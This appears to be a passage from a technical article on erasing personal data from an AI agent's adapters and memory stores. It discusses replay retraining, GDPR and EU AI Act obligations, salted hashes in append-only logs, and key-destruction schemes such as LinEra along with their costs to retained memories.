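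In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on one task after another retained only 19.3% of what it had learned from the first task after five more updates. When they used replay, mixing a sample of the earlier material into each update, it retained 84.8%. An operator can draw such samples from the log, but the sampling program must check for tombstones, or the model may be trained on the deleted email again.

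The amount of work depends on when the problem started. If the email arrived in March and the owner discovers it in December, the operator has to repeat nine months of updates. An auditor can then repeat the training from the saved adapter and confirm, without needing the email, that the remaining items produce the new weights.

If the new adapter still pays $850 invoices because another item taught it to, the deletion has not failed.

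### What the law requires

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when a firm no longer needs the data or when the person withdraws the consent the firm relied on. Exceptions include data the firm must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. A firm in a dispute over the $850 payment may therefore be able to keep the email until the dispute ends.

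The GDPR has no specific rule for model weights. In its Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, advised that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so authorities have to judge each case. If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, the authorities may be able to order the deletion of the data or even of the model. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance from the UK's regulator, which accepts that a firm may be unable to correct or erase data without retraining or deleting the model. Deleting one adapter loses much less than deleting a whole model, which is a practical reason to keep what an agent learns in adapters.

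Other rules require firms to keep records. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Article 26(6) requires organisations that use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

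An assistant that only pays invoices probably doesn't count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 requires a record of events but doesn't expressly require the text that the system learned from, so a firm can't assume that the AI Act entitles it to keep every email in a provenance log forever.

### Erasing items from an append-only log

The provenance log may hold the last full copy of the email, and an append-only log is designed to prevent its removal. Some systems are designed to keep the full record. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, which never deletes old versions of a memory but marks them as outdated and leaves them out of normal searches. An email marked this way is still stored, so an auditor can see the full history, but anyone else with access to the store can too.

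A better arrangement is to keep only hashes in the permanent log and put the text in a separate store that allows deletion. Nagaraj's hash chain would permit this, because each link depends on the hash of a batch and not on the batch itself. The operator should hash each item separately and then combine the hashes, because if the log had only one hash for a batch of 20 items, deleting one item would leave an auditor unable to check the other 19.

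A hash of a short or predictable text can still reveal the text. Someone who knows the wording of the email except for a whole-dollar amount up to $10,000 can hash all 10,000 versions in well under a second and find the one that matches. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each item before hashing it, and deleting that number when deleting the text.

Destroying encryption keys deals with backups as well. The operator encrypts each item and later destroys its key, so every old copy becomes unreadable wherever it is. Ameur and colleagues' system, LinEra, extends this to derived memories by computing the key of each one from the keys of its parents. In simplified form, for the invoice rule:

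key(rule) = hash(key(owner's message), key(email), key(assistant's note), the rule's own secret)

Once the operator destroys the email's key, nobody can compute the key for the rule or for the payment guide derived from it. The system doesn't have to find the copies first. In tests, an attacker with all the files and the current keys recovered none of the 71 secrets.

This protection can destroy a great deal of legitimate memory. LinEra counts everything in the model's context as a parent, and a memory is lost if any of its sources is forgotten. If a memory descends from f messages and the operator forgets a random share p of all messages, the chance that it survives is about:

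(1 − p)ᶠ

If a memory is deleted whenever any of its source messages is forgotten, forgetting 1% of messages leaves a memory with four sources a 96% chance of being kept, and one with 100 sources a 37% chance. In tests with the 7-billion-parameter model, forgetting 1% of messages erased 73% of the memories when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. Counting only the three most similar items as parents also reduced the loss, but it left the subject of 13 of the 71 secrets exposed.

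Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving messages restored most of their value. With another model, a question-answering score fell from 28.5 to 16.1 after the deletion and rose to 26.9 after the rewriting. An operator can therefore reduce the damage by consolidating in small batches and keeping the clean source text.

LinEra also leaves the lineage graph unencrypted, so an attacker can still see that a deleted item existed, when the system stored it, and how many memories came from it. Destroying the current key doesn't help if a backup still holds a copy of it. The method also can't erase text that someone copied out earlier, the same fact in another message, or anything in the model's weights.

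A firm can avoid some of these problems by storing less. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests removing sensitive fields before storage, keeping records for a shorter time and not recording some material at all. For the accounts assistant, the log could omit a supplier's personal phone number but keep the sentence about the $900 limit.

After an erasure, an auditor can still verify the hash chain but can no longer replay the update that used the email or measure the email's effect through attribution. Before destroying the text, the operator should therefore trace everything derived from the email, train the clean adapter and compare it with the old one.
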